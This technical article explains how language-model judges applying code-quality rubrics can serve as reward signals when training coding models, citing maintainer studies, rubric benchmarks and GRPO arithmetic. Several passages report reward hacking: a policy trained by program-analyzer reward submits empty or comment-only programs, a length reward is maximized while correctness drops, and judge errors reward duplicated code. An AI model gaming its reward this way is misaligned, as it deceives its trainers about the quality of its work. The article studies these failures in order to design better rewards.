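# Language-model judges with code-quality rubrics as graders in reinforcement learning

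## Why tests are not enough and what a judge is meant to add

The usual way to train a language model to write code rewards programs for passing their tests and ignores everything else about them. A language-model judge is meant to add a measure of code quality. The judge is a second model that reads each program and scores it against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as clear names and no duplicated logic. The first model is then trained to increase that score.

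### How test results train a model

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from scored attempts. The model, called the policy, receives a task, such as a bug report and the repository that contains the bug. In one complete attempt, called a rollout, it opens and edits files, may run commands, and ends with a patch. A script then applies the patch, runs the tests and returns a number called the reward. In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the steps in high-reward rollouts more probable and those in low-reward rollouts less probable, then the process repeats. Nobody has to show the policy a correct solution. *CodeLift* (2026), a paper on test-derived rewards, describes the all-or-nothing scheme as a standard recipe for training software-engineering agents.

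Test suites are attractive as graders because they apply the same rule every time. *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe's overview of the field, credits this determinism with making rewards harder to exploit and long training runs more stable.

A reward based only on tests carries no information beyond what the tests check. Two patches that both pass earn the same reward of 1, even if one is much easier to read. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares several rollouts on the same task. If every rollout in a group passes, the policy learns nothing from that group because no rollout scores above the average. *SWE-RM* (2025) criticizes test feedback in general because it cannot distinguish between two successes or between two failures. Using the fraction of tests passed as the reward gives finer gradations, but *CodeLift* found that fraction an unreliable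 sign of patch quality, since one demanding test or a hundred trivial ones may cover the same feature. *CodeLift* therefore gives more weight to tests that few patches pass, which better measures what the code does but still doesn't measure how readable it is.

### What the tests leave out

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares two versions of a JavaScript function that slices a string by visible characters, so that an emoji counts as one unit. A human contributor wrote one version and an AI agent the other. Both pass all 26 of the project's tests, so a test-based reward would have been 1 for both. The human version calls the library's existing helper for counting visible characters. The agent did not use that helper. It wrote a private one that walks through the string and collects every break point, and it added type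 checks that METR considered redundant. METR estimated that bringing the agent's whole submission up to standard would take 15 minutes.

Developers call the missing properties readability and maintainability. Readability is how easily another person can understand the code, which depends on fitting names, a plain structure and the absence of unnecessary length. Maintainability is how easily someone can analyse and change the code later, which depends on duplication, complexity and whether new code follows the conventions of the surrounding codebase. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a systematic review of 628 studies, takes both properties from ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for software product quality, and treats correctness, speed and security as separate dimensions. In the narrow sense that matters for these judges, "code quality" means readability and maintainability and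 excludes correctness.

Kadam cites two analyses suggesting that working code can still be poorly written. One found style or maintainability problems in 1,930 of 4,066 ChatGPT solutions, and the other, on C# tasks, found almost no correlation between correctness and structural quality (r = 0.075). Both relied on automatic measurements of finished code. Asking developers gives better evidence, because the problems an analyser flags are not necessarily the ones developers would complain about.

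### What maintainers turned down

In a 2025 METR study, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and may accept, or "merge"). Four passed the project's tests, but none of the 15 was fit to merge. Of the four that passed, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had broader faults such as verbose or brittle code. The sample is very small, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects.

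METR (2026) repeated the exercise at a larger scale, this time with four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-generated pull requests covering 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-validated GitHub issues from 12 Python repositories (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Five models wrote the patches, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The main analysis included only patches that passed the benchmark's automated tests. METR counted patches that failed as ones the maintainers would also have rejected, and a side check on 27 issues found one exception. Maintainers worked in GitHub as they normally would. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch, although it concedes that they may sometimes have guessed. For each patch, they accepted it or requested changes, gave a main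 reason, and estimated how far along it was towards being mergeable.

To avoid blaming the models for reviewers' inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 "golden" patches, the human-written changes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average golden patch as about 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of the disagreement was about minor remaining changes. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%.

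On that adjusted scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after allowing for their inconsistency, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The gap appeared in all three repositories, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest, and METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient when they saw the same issue again.

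The adjustment is imprecise because the 68% comes from only 47 patches. A simple binomial interval around it runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty. A raw acceptance rate of 34% could therefore mean an adjusted score anywhere between 42% and 62%. There is still clearly a gap, but its exact size is uncertain.

For judges, the reasons for the refusals matter more than the total. METR sorted them into failures of core functionality, damage to other code, and poor code quality, meaning verbose code or code that ignores the project's standards. Only code quality is clearly a job for a quality judge. Better tests would catch a patch that passes the current ones without fixing the bug, so part of the 24 points is a reason to write more tests. The mix of reasons shifted as models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the overall acceptance rate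 hardly changed, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing on quality alone. The step to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly an improvement in quality.

Several features of METR's study limit how widely its result applies. The models had one attempt and could not respond to review, whereas human contributors usually can. The maintainers had no automated style checks to help them. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the sample is about a year old, and the top score on the benchmark had reached 97% by September 2026, according to Kadam. METR's numbers are therefore dated, and the benchmark's tests now barely distinguish the best models from one another.

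*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, and poor readability was not one of its categories. Faults in the code accounted for 133 rejections, all for failed builds or tests, or for wrong or incomplete implementations. Another 188 were rejected for reasons such as duplicating existing work or adding a feature nobody wanted. This does not contradict METR, because maintainers who close an unwanted submission have little reason to comment on its variable names. It does suggest that quality decides the outcome mainly when the change is welcome and already works.

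### What a judge is, and what it is not

A judge is a language model that someone has prompted to score or compare pieces of code. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, write it as a function, which in slightly simplified notation is

J(T, C, X, R) → (Y, E, F).

T is the type of evaluation, which can be scoring one candidate, comparing two, or ranking several. C is the set of criteria, X is the code under evaluation, and R is an optional reference, such as a known good solution. The judge returns a verdict Y and, if asked, an explanation E and suggestions for improvement F. A rubric is C written as a list, often with weights. The judge scores each criterion yes or no, or on a scale. For example, the criterion "Uses existing helpers where the codebase has them" would have distinguished the two string-slicing functions.

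Three other sources of a quality signal are easy to confuse with a prompted judge:

- A linter score counts violations of fixed rules, such as an unused import or a repeated block, and involves no opinion on whether a name suits the thing it names.
- A trained reward model is a network whose weights engineers have fitted to labelled examples so that it outputs a score, as with the 30-billion-parameter model in *SWE-RM*, whereas a prompted judge takes its standard from text that anyone can edit.
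- Human preference labels are people's own choices between pieces of code, which can train a reward model or check a judge but are too slow and costly to collect for every rollout.

Linters take the fewest resources of these to run, but their warning counts are a poor guide to what maintainers want, so they do little to remove the need for a judge. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers had merged 73.5% of the AI refactorings studied, many of which introduced new warnings from Pylint, a widely used Python linter. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looked at AI pull requests that maintainers merged or closed without comment. For the Codex agent, rejected requests added quality warnings more often than accepted ones (46.6% versus 29.8%), but this pattern was weak across agents.

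### The case in four premises

A real gap in quality does not by itself justify training on a judge. METR suspects that better prompting could fix many of the faults its maintainers found. Kadam's controlled comparison gives some reason to doubt this. Asking models for better quality in a single call raised the number of analyser warnings and left complexity and judge scores almost unchanged. Robeyns (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, also makes an economic argument for training, since a model trained to write better code costs no more to run, while a loop of review and revision adds cost every time it is used.

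The argument for using a judge as the source of reward then needs four things to be true:

1. Tests miss qualities that maintainers value.
2. People can write those qualities down as criteria.
3. A judge applying the criteria ranks code as experts would.
4. The ranking still holds for code from a policy trained to please the judge.

METR's maintainer study supports the claim that tests miss something in mature projects with high standards. A better-controlled study would hold behaviour fixed by giving maintainers pairs of patches that pass the same thorough test suite, then record how often they reject one on quality alone. METR also raised the possibility that documentation and formatting will matter less once AI systems do most of the maintenance, but thought this somewhat unlikely because large projects seem to need them whoever does the work.

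These qualities may be hard to write down, because much of a maintainer's judgement is habit, and the 68% acceptance of golden patches suggests that experienced people disagree about the last details. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which open-source maintainers turned their idea of "mergeable" into gradable criteria, so writing the qualities down is at least possible. It would be evidence that a rubric captures them if two developers who apply it to the same code reach the same scores, and if code that satisfies it also satisfies a maintainer of the project who did not help write the rubric.

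The natural way to test the judge's ranking is to have experts score the same code and measure their agreement with the judge, using a correlation or a kappa, a statistic that discounts the matches expected by chance. For the result to be meaningful, all the code should already work; otherwise the judge gets credit for spotting bugs. Researchers also need to report how well the experts agree with one another, because a judge that matches one developer as well as a second developer does has little room to improve. He and colleagues found that software-engineering studies of judges typically measured alignment with humans on a few hundred samples, and that existing benchmarks covered correctness much better than readability.

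The requirement most specific to reinforcement learning is that the judge's ranking survive training, and agreement on a fixed set of code cannot establish that. Let j = q + e, where j is the judge's score for a piece of code, q is the quality an expert would assign to it, and e is the judge's error. Training can raise j by raising either q or e, and the update does not distinguish between them. Suppose a judge gives a slight bonus for a comment above every function. On ordinary code, the bonus barely lowers the correlation between j and q, but a policy under training can easily collect it. *SWE-RM* reports a related result for reward models trained to score whether patches work, rather than code quality. Two models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several finished attempts led to very different outcomes when each served as the reward in training. A proper test of a quality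 judge therefore needs a training run, a control run that differs only in lacking the judge's reward, and a held-out measure of quality that played no part in training. The most convincing measure would be developers comparing code from the two policies without knowing which is which.

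## Turning a style guide into criteria a judge can score

Style guides are meant for people who already share most of the author's judgement. "Functions should do one thing" works as advice because a colleague can guess what counts as one thing in a given codebase. A judge given the same sentence has to interpret it afresh each time, and may do so differently from one rollout to the next. Much of the work of writing a rubric is therefore deciding in advance what terms like "one thing" mean.

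### One rule, rewritten

This Python function adds up the paid orders and saves the total:

```python
def save_report(orders, path):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if order.status == "paid":
            total += order.amount
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        f.write(f"Total: {total}\n")
```

One reader could say that it does one thing, which is to save the report. Another could count four: filtering, adding, opening a file and writing to it. To be decidable, a criterion has to name something visible in the code:

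> No function both calculates a value and writes it to a file, database or network. Calling another function to do the calculation does not count as calculating.

`save_report` fails because it adds up amounts in a loop and then writes the result to a file. It passes once a developer moves the loop into its own function, `paid_total(orders)`. Without the criterion's second sentence, a strict judge might fail the repaired version too, since it still gets a total and writes it. The new wording is also narrower than the old rule. A function that parses dates and validates email addresses does two things, but it passes because it doesn't write anything.

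Careful reviewers would disagree about this function:

```python
def withdraw(account, amount):
    if amount > account.balance:
        raise InsufficientFunds(account.id)
    account.balance -= amount
    account.save()
```

If `save()` writes to a database, the function fails the criterion. Some reviewers would approve, because separating the arithmetic from the database lets a developer test the withdrawal rule on its own. Others would object that checking, subtracting and saving together make up one withdrawal, and that someone could call a separate subtracting function and forget to save. Both groups understand the code but disagree about which future mistake is more likely. The criterion makes the judge's answer repeatable, but not necessarily correct. The criterion's author could add an exception for objects that save their own state, though each such exception makes the rubric more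 specific to one project's conventions.

### Choosing a format

Harbor's *Judge Criteria*, the documentation for a toolkit that scores the work of AI agents, shows how little configuration a judge needs. In Harbor's format, the criterion above and a vaguer one could look like this:

```toml
[judge]
judge = "anthropic/claude-sonnet-5"
files = ["/app/report.py"]
mode = "individual"

[[criterion]]
description = """No function both calculates a value and writes it
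to a file, database or network. Calling another function to do the
calculation does not count as calculating."""
type = "binary"
weight = 2.0

[[criterion]]
description = "How readable is the code?"
type = "likert"
points = 5
weight = 1.0

[scoring]
aggregation = "weighted-mean"
```

The judge reads one file and answers each criterion in a separate call. A "yes" becomes 1 and anything else becomes 0. An answer on a scale of 1 to n becomes (answer − 1)/(n − 1), so 4 out of 5 becomes 0.75. If the judge rates the readability of `save_report` at 4, the function scores (2 × 0 + 1 × 0.75)/3 = 0.25. Moving the loop out raises the score to 0.92 if the readability rating stays the same.

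Harbor also offers a "required-pass" rule, which returns 1 only if every non-optional criterion has a value above zero. Under that rule, a readability rating of 2 out of 5 counts as a pass. If a call to the judge times out, Harbor records an error message and a zero for each affected criterion, so someone who looks only at the scores could mistake the timeout for bad code.

The simplest rubric asks for a single overall score, which leaves the judge to decide what matters and how much. A developer who sees a 6 out of 10 cannot tell what went wrong. With separate criteria, the developer can see how each one is weighted and where the code lost points. However, separate criteria miss any problem the rubric's author forgot to list, which a judge forming an overall impression might have caught.

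Yes/no criteria are easier to apply consistently than graded ones, but they don't show how badly code fails. Code with one duplicated line and code with a hundred both fail "no duplicated logic". Splitting a quality into many yes/no items can recover some of this detail. A graded scale keeps the detail in one item, but "3 out of 5" means little unless the rubric describes what each point on the scale looks like.

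A judge can also compare two versions of the code instead of scoring each alone. This is often easier because choosing the more readable of two functions requires no absolute standard. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of rollouts. Scoring eight rollouts separately takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28. Comparing each rollout with one reference solution keeps the number at eight, but may penalize good code that takes a different approach.

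Rubrics also differ in how specific their criteria are to a task. A criterion such as "names describe what variables hold" can be written once and used for any task, but it would not have caught the duplicated helper in METR's string-slicing example. A criterion that mentions the library's own helper would have caught it, but someone has to write that criterion for that task.

The same example shows why a judge needs context. A judge that sees only the new function can assess names, nesting and length. With a diff, which lists the lines a patch adds and removes, it can also spot unrelated edits. But neither the function nor the diff shows that a suitable helper exists elsewhere in the repository. An agent judge can look for one by opening files and running commands, although it is slower and more expensive, according to Harbor. Another option is to explore the repository once, before any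 grading, and put the findings into the rubric. A judge can then check from the diff alone whether the patch calls a helper named in the criterion.

### A checklist written after reading the repository

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, tested the second remedy in January 2026. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write a new rubric for every task. They aimed to verify patches, which mostly means finding the ones that work, so their results are only indirect evidence about quality judges.

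The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, received a description of the problem and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It had up to 30 turns to search files, read code and run commands, with no access to the hidden tests, the human fix or the version history. It then wrote yes/no criteria under four headings:

- File Change (4 to 8 items) covers whether the edits are small, in the right place and sufficient.
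- Spec Alignment (3 to 6 items) covers whether the patch does what the issue describes.
- Integrity (3 to 6 items) covers cheating and needless disruption, such as weakened tests or mass renaming.
- Runtime (3 to 6 items) covers whether the code is likely to behave as intended when it runs.

Each criterion also received a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). A second model, GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, then marked each criterion 0 or 1. It saw the problem, the rubric and the final patch, but not the steps that had led to the patch, because earlier work had found that an agent's reasoning can sway a verifier. With wᵢ as the weight of a criterion and sᵢ as its mark, the patch's score is

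S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

A patch that satisfies criteria worth 34 points out of 40 therefore scores 0.85.

To test the scores, the researchers had two smaller models each write 16 patches for every one of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. They selected the highest-scoring patch for each problem and ran the hidden tests on it, then did the same with patches selected in several other ways.

| How the patch was selected | Problems solved, Qwen3-32B patches | Problems solved, Qwen3-Coder-30B patches |
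|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other 15 | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own fix | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| One overall score from a judge | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written without the repository | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Rubric written with the repository | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice, using the hidden tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

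The figures for rubrics written without the repository are calculated from the drops of 4.0 and 1.4 points that Raghavendra and colleagues report. Without repository access, the checklist did slightly worse than a single overall score on one set of patches and 2.6 points better on the other. Splitting the judgement into separate criteria may therefore have helped less than knowing the codebase did. The differences are also small for a test of 500 problems. The researchers report an uncertainty of about 2.2 points for the 54.2% figure, so the 1.4-point drop could be noise.

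Repository access could help an agent write more specific criteria. For one task, the rubric written without access included a criterion about targeting the right code paths in the parser and leaving unrelated operators alone, which left the judge to determine which code paths were right. With access, the agent wrote a criterion that named the method to add and the class to add it to.

The model that wrote the rubric mattered more than the one that applied it. Replacing the grader with the cheaper GPT-5-mini reduced the share of problems solved from 54.2% to 52.6%, and a high reasoning setting raised it to 55.0%. When weaker models wrote the rubrics, the share fell to about 45% or 43%. Grading was also consistent. When GPT-5 marked 100 of Sonnet's criteria five times each, only two received different marks, compared with nine for criteria written by the much weaker Qwen3-32B. This consistency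 shows that the wording leaves little room for interpretation, but it doesn't show that the criteria belong in the rubric.

Some rubric criteria caught faults that the hidden tests missed. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when users saved a figure with a smaller chart set inside it. A candidate patch stopped the crash by reporting the inner chart's size as zero, and it passed the hidden tests. The rubric required the inner chart to keep its position and size, which the patch did not ensure. But a criterion for a task in the web framework Django was too narrow. It limited the change to lines 1218–1230 of one file, though a good fix could have changed lines outside that range.

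To see how common each kind was, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the rubrics' verdicts on 100 problems as useful or not. Where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful and 46% as over-specified, redundant or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 is from the same model family as the grader, so the 54% is weak evidence that the rubrics were right. The human-written fixes that the projects had adopted averaged only 0.82 under Sonnet's rubrics. They lost points mainly under File Change, where the agent had guessed the locations of the edits too precisely.

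The experiment's classification scheme counted purely stylistic complaints as unhelpful criteria, which makes sense for a tool meant to find working patches. A readability rubric would need to include some of those complaints. The experiment shows how to write criteria that a judge can apply to code, but the hidden tests that decided success measured only behaviour.

The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to write rubrics by imitating 2,000 of Sonnet's sessions, but they did not train a code-writing model on the scores. They left reinforcement learning with the scores to future work and named reward hacking as one of the difficulties. Two months later, *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a post on Scale's website, still listed reinforcement learning under next steps.

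### Criteria written by maintainers

Lu and colleagues recruited more than 20 open-source developers for FrontierCode, a benchmark of "mergeable" code from the company Cognition. The developers built 150 tasks from 36 repositories they maintain. Each task took its developer over 40 hours, which included deciding what went into the rubric, which criteria were essential and how much weight to give the others.

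A model judges only some of these criteria:

| What the criterion covers | How FrontierCode checks it | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs tests on the patch | The tests |
| Correct behaviour when good solutions vary widely | A model adapts the tests or the application code to fit the patch, and then the tests run | The tests, after a model's edits |
| Build, style checks and damage to existing features | Runs a command | The command's exit code |
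| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they should fail | The tests |
| Scope | Checks which files and how many lines changed, and sometimes has a model check the kind of change | A script, sometimes with a model |
| Code quality | A model reads the diff with a written prompt | Whether the model's score reaches a threshold |

Ordinary tests were preferred for anything a script could decide, and a model judged softer qualities such as readability, idiomatic code and adherence to the project's preferred architecture.

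A criterion is a blocker if a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted total of the criteria it satisfies. Blockers include correctness but can also cover speed, scope or design. Readability and style are usually non-blockers, so they affect a patch's score only if it passes every blocker.

Under Scale's weighted average, a patch that fails one 3-point must-have criterion in a 40-point rubric still scores 0.925, whereas in FrontierCode a patch that fails one blocker scores zero. The choice of scoring rule can make the same model look strong or weak. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), an Arabic news report, describes a benchmark from Alibaba and several Asian universities with 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria for 273 programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 69.9% of the criteria on average, but it satisfied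 every criterion on only 26.4% of the tasks. The criteria covered whether the agent did what the user requested rather than how readable its code was, but the same arithmetic applies to any rubric.

Lu and colleagues checked each rubric in several rounds. The rubric's author first acted as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tried to get a passing score with a bad solution. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, looked for further loopholes. The author then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference. If it failed, the rubric was too rigid. Next, the author wrote four solutions of varying quality to see whether their scores spread out between 0 and 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher reviewed the result, and most tasks went back for revision more than once. Researchers also solved a random subset of the tasks themselves.

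These are sensible precautions, and anyone writing a rubric for training could copy them. But they depend heavily on one person's standard. The rubric's author writes both the criteria and the four solutions that calibrate them, so the scores may spread out neatly along a scale that another maintainer would dispute. Lu and colleagues don't report how often two maintainers scoring the same patch independently would agree.

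Several of the strongest claims about FrontierCode come only from Cognition. The company says the benchmark's false positive rate is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, which would mean that it passes far fewer bad solutions. Elsewhere, the same announcement uses the 81% figure for a different measurement, the reduction in all misclassifications (including good solutions that fail) relative to "other leading benchmarks". Cognition has also kept the tasks private so that they do not leak into training data, which is reasonable but makes outside checks harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry in its catalogue of benchmarks, is labelled "Not enough info" and takes its results from Cognition's own leaderboard. Cognition also has a stake in the results because it trains its own coding models, according to its *Research* page.

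The benchmark's second version appeared on 27 October 2026. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the highest scores at that date were 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 54.6% and 53.3% on the previous version. The new tasks are larger and have 43% more blockers, and extra blockers alone can lower a score considerably. A model with a 95% chance of passing each blocker, independently of the others, would pass all ten blockers on a task 60% of the time, but all fourteen only 49% of the time.

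### What survives being written down

The criteria that work best describe something a reader can point to in the diff. A judge can check whether a patch calls a particular helper, edits unrelated files or leaves debugging code behind, and two developers would rarely disagree about the answer. A script could check many of these just as well, which is why FrontierCode uses tests and commands for so much of its grading. That leaves the judge with the qualities that are hardest to define, such as whether a name fits or whether a structure is easy to follow. A rubric can include criteria for those too, but the more precise the wording, the more it excludes, as the `save_report` example showed.

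Project conventions can also be turned into criteria if the rubric's author knows them. FrontierCode's maintainers knew them, but Scale's agent had to infer them from the code, and it sometimes turned one acceptable solution into a requirement. Scale's method costs about $0.25 per rubric and a third of a cent to grade each patch. At 40 hours per task, building 1,000 training tasks FrontierCode's way would take one person about 20 years of full-time work, although those hours cover building the whole task as well as its criteria. Large training runs will therefore probably rely on model-written rubrics, perhaps with some human editing.

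Maintainability is a harder problem because it concerns changes that nobody has made yet. One FrontierCode task required a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, for printing every warning in a program. For messages several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the standard error stream. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING()`, and made that a blocker. Both versions print the same text today. They will differ only if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, because Claude's version would then send only the first line of each message to the new place.

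The maintainer's criterion is easy to score, and most programmers would probably call it good advice, but it is still a forecast. If nobody ever changes `LOG_WARNING()`, the rejected version will have done no harm. Similarly, moving code into a shared helper saves work if a second use for it turns up, and otherwise gives readers one more function to look up. A project's maintainer can often guess which will happen because they know its plans and history. A judge can apply that guess once someone has written it down, but it can't tell from the patch whether the guess is right. Someone would have to make the later change to both versions and compare the effort, which neither Lu and colleagues nor Raghavendra and colleagues did.

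## How judge scores become a training signal

A rubric score alone doesn't tell a training algorithm what to change. GRPO, the method that compares several rollouts of one task, turns scores into weight updates in six steps:

1. The policy produces several rollouts of the same task.
2. A script runs the tests on each rollout's code.
3. The judge marks the code against each criterion in the rubric.
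4. A formula turns the marks and the test result into one reward per rollout.
5. A second formula compares each reward with the group's average, which gives the rollout's advantage.
6. An update to the policy's weights makes rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

The policy then attempts the next batch of tasks with its new weights. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, ran this loop without the tests on questions in medicine and science, with 16 rollouts per question. One of their rewards was the weighted share of criteria that an answer satisfied, the same calculation that Scale later used to score patches. For code, the formula needs one more factor, g, for the tests:

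r = g × (Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ)

As in Scale's formula, wₖ is a criterion's weight and sₖ is its mark, which here can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The correctness gate g is 1 if the code passes all its tests and 0 otherwise, so code that fails a test gets a reward of 0, however readable it is. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria the rubric has.

For rollout i in a group of G rollouts, GRPO then computes the advantage

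Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. Training on these ratings produced the best models overall, though GPT-4o-mini both gave the ratings and graded the final medical answers.

### Four attempts at one task

Suppose the task is the string-slicing function from METR's comparison. The rubric has four yes/no criteria: descriptive names (weight 1), single-purpose functions (2), reuse of existing helpers (3) and useful comments (1). The policy generates four rollouts.

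| Rollout | Tests | Criteria satisfied | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the judge wrongly credits B with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | All except comments | 6/7 | +0.96 | +0.70 |
| B | Pass | Single purpose only | 2/7 | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| C | Fail | Irrelevant, because of the gate | 0 | −1.35 | −1.71 |
| D | Pass | All except naming | 6/7 | +0.96 | +0.70 |

The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so A's advantage is (0.857 − 0.5)/0.371, or about 0.96. Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G when calculating the standard deviation, which makes every advantage in a group of four 13% smaller.

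The last column shows the effect of one judging mistake. Suppose B wrote a private helper with a name similar to the library helper's, and the judge, which was given only the diff, mistook it for the library's. B's score rises from 2/7 to 5/7 and its advantage from −0.58 to +0.30. The update now makes the duplicated helper more likely instead of less. The other three advantages also change, even though the judge scored those rollouts correctly.

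B's advantage becomes positive when its score passes 4/7. Wrongly crediting B with good naming would have raised its score only to 3/7, so training would still discourage B, but less strongly. Mistakes on heavily weighted criteria therefore cause the most harm, and reuse, which has the largest weight here, is also the hardest criterion to check from a diff.

GRPO applies one advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the rollout, so A's missing comments receive the same +0.96 as its use of the library's helper. *Ockhamareto* (2026), a paper on generating unit tests, describes this as a problem when parts of an output contribute very differently to the reward. The policy can learn which part mattered only from many groups in which that part varies. GRPO also limits the size of each update. With the settings Robeyns used, an update stops raising a token's probability once it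 has risen by 28% and stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20%. A small penalty also limits how far the policy drifts from a reference model.

### Why the code has to pass first

In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (NeurIPS, 2025), Yao, Wang and colleagues describe REAL, a system that takes its quality signal from program analyzers instead of a language-model judge. In early experiments, they left tests out of the reward and rewarded code only for having no detectable defects. The policy learned to submit empty programs or only comments, which earned the reward because they had no code for the analyzers to flag.

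They later compared several rewards on a set of Python problems. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each trained model's code passed the tests, satisfied the analyzer, or did both, for models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | Tests, 0.5B | Analyzer, 0.5B | Both, 0.5B | Tests, 7B | Analyzer, 7B | Both, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19.7 | 21.8 | 5.0 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
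| Tests only | 25.1 | 17.3 | 7.5 | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| Analyzer only | 4.4 | 99.8 | 4.4 | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 |
| Tests and analyzer | 30.6 | 95.6 | 29.1 | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 |

The small model almost stopped solving problems when the analyzer was its only reward. The large one lost only 2.5 points, perhaps because it could already write working programs and needed only to add what the analyzer checked for. The analyzer was MyPy, which checks Python's type annotations, so "maintainability" meant something much narrower than a maintainer's opinion. As Kadam points out, Yao and colleagues also measured quality with the same detectors that supplied the reward. The analyzer columns therefore show that training raised the scores it was rewarded for, but they are little evidence of whether developers would prefer the code.

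A judge with a rubric could make the same mistake, because many sensible criteria describe the absence of a fault. An empty file, for example, meets the criterion that `save_report` did not meet. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a response the full weight of every fault it avoids. If good properties are worth 7 points and avoiding faults such as leftover debugging code is worth 3, an empty file scores 3/10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive weights alone, so the empty file scores 0. With either formula, the correctness gate sets the empty file's reward to 0, provided the tests require the program to do something.

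### A gate or a weighted sum

Yao and colleagues did not use a gate. Their remedy was a weighted sum,

r = α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed,

with a reward of −1 for code that doesn't run. They also trained with an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which doesn't calculate advantages from a group's average. With α at 0.5, an empty file that counted as runnable would earn 0.5. So would a fully working program with one missing type annotation, because the quality term is 0 as soon as the analyzer finds any defect.

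A weighted sum lets high quality offset broken behaviour, to an extent that depends on the weights. Robeyns gave 0.2 of the reward to formatting, 0.3 to tests and 0.5 to an analyzer's quality score. A well-formatted program that fails every test but has perfect quality therefore receives 0.7. An equally well-formatted program that passes every test but has a quality score of 2/7 receives 0.64, so the update would favour the broken program. In Robeyns's experiments, adding the quality reward did not harm correctness for two models with about 3 billion parameters. For a 1-billion-parameter model, however, the average share of tests passed on held-out problems fell from 0.305 to 0.217. This drop is consistent with the concern that quality can offset broken behaviour, but the experiments included no run with a gate for comparison.

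In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) made the comparison in mathematics, training models on competition problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn. In one run, the model maximized it within about 100 training steps, while its correctness temporarily fell. Lowering the weight on length to three-quarters or a half barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. With ordinary GRPO, this condition raised accuracy on AIME, a hard competition, from 50.2% to 53.3%, but accuracy fell by about a point on three of the other four benchmarks. The condition worked better with their own variant of GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding the rewards together. With that variant, AIME accuracy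 rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and accuracy fell slightly on only one benchmark.

These results give only modest support for gating, since they involve a token limit, which is far easier to check than readability. The empty programs in REAL are a stronger reason to gate, because a gate removes the reward for that particular strategy.

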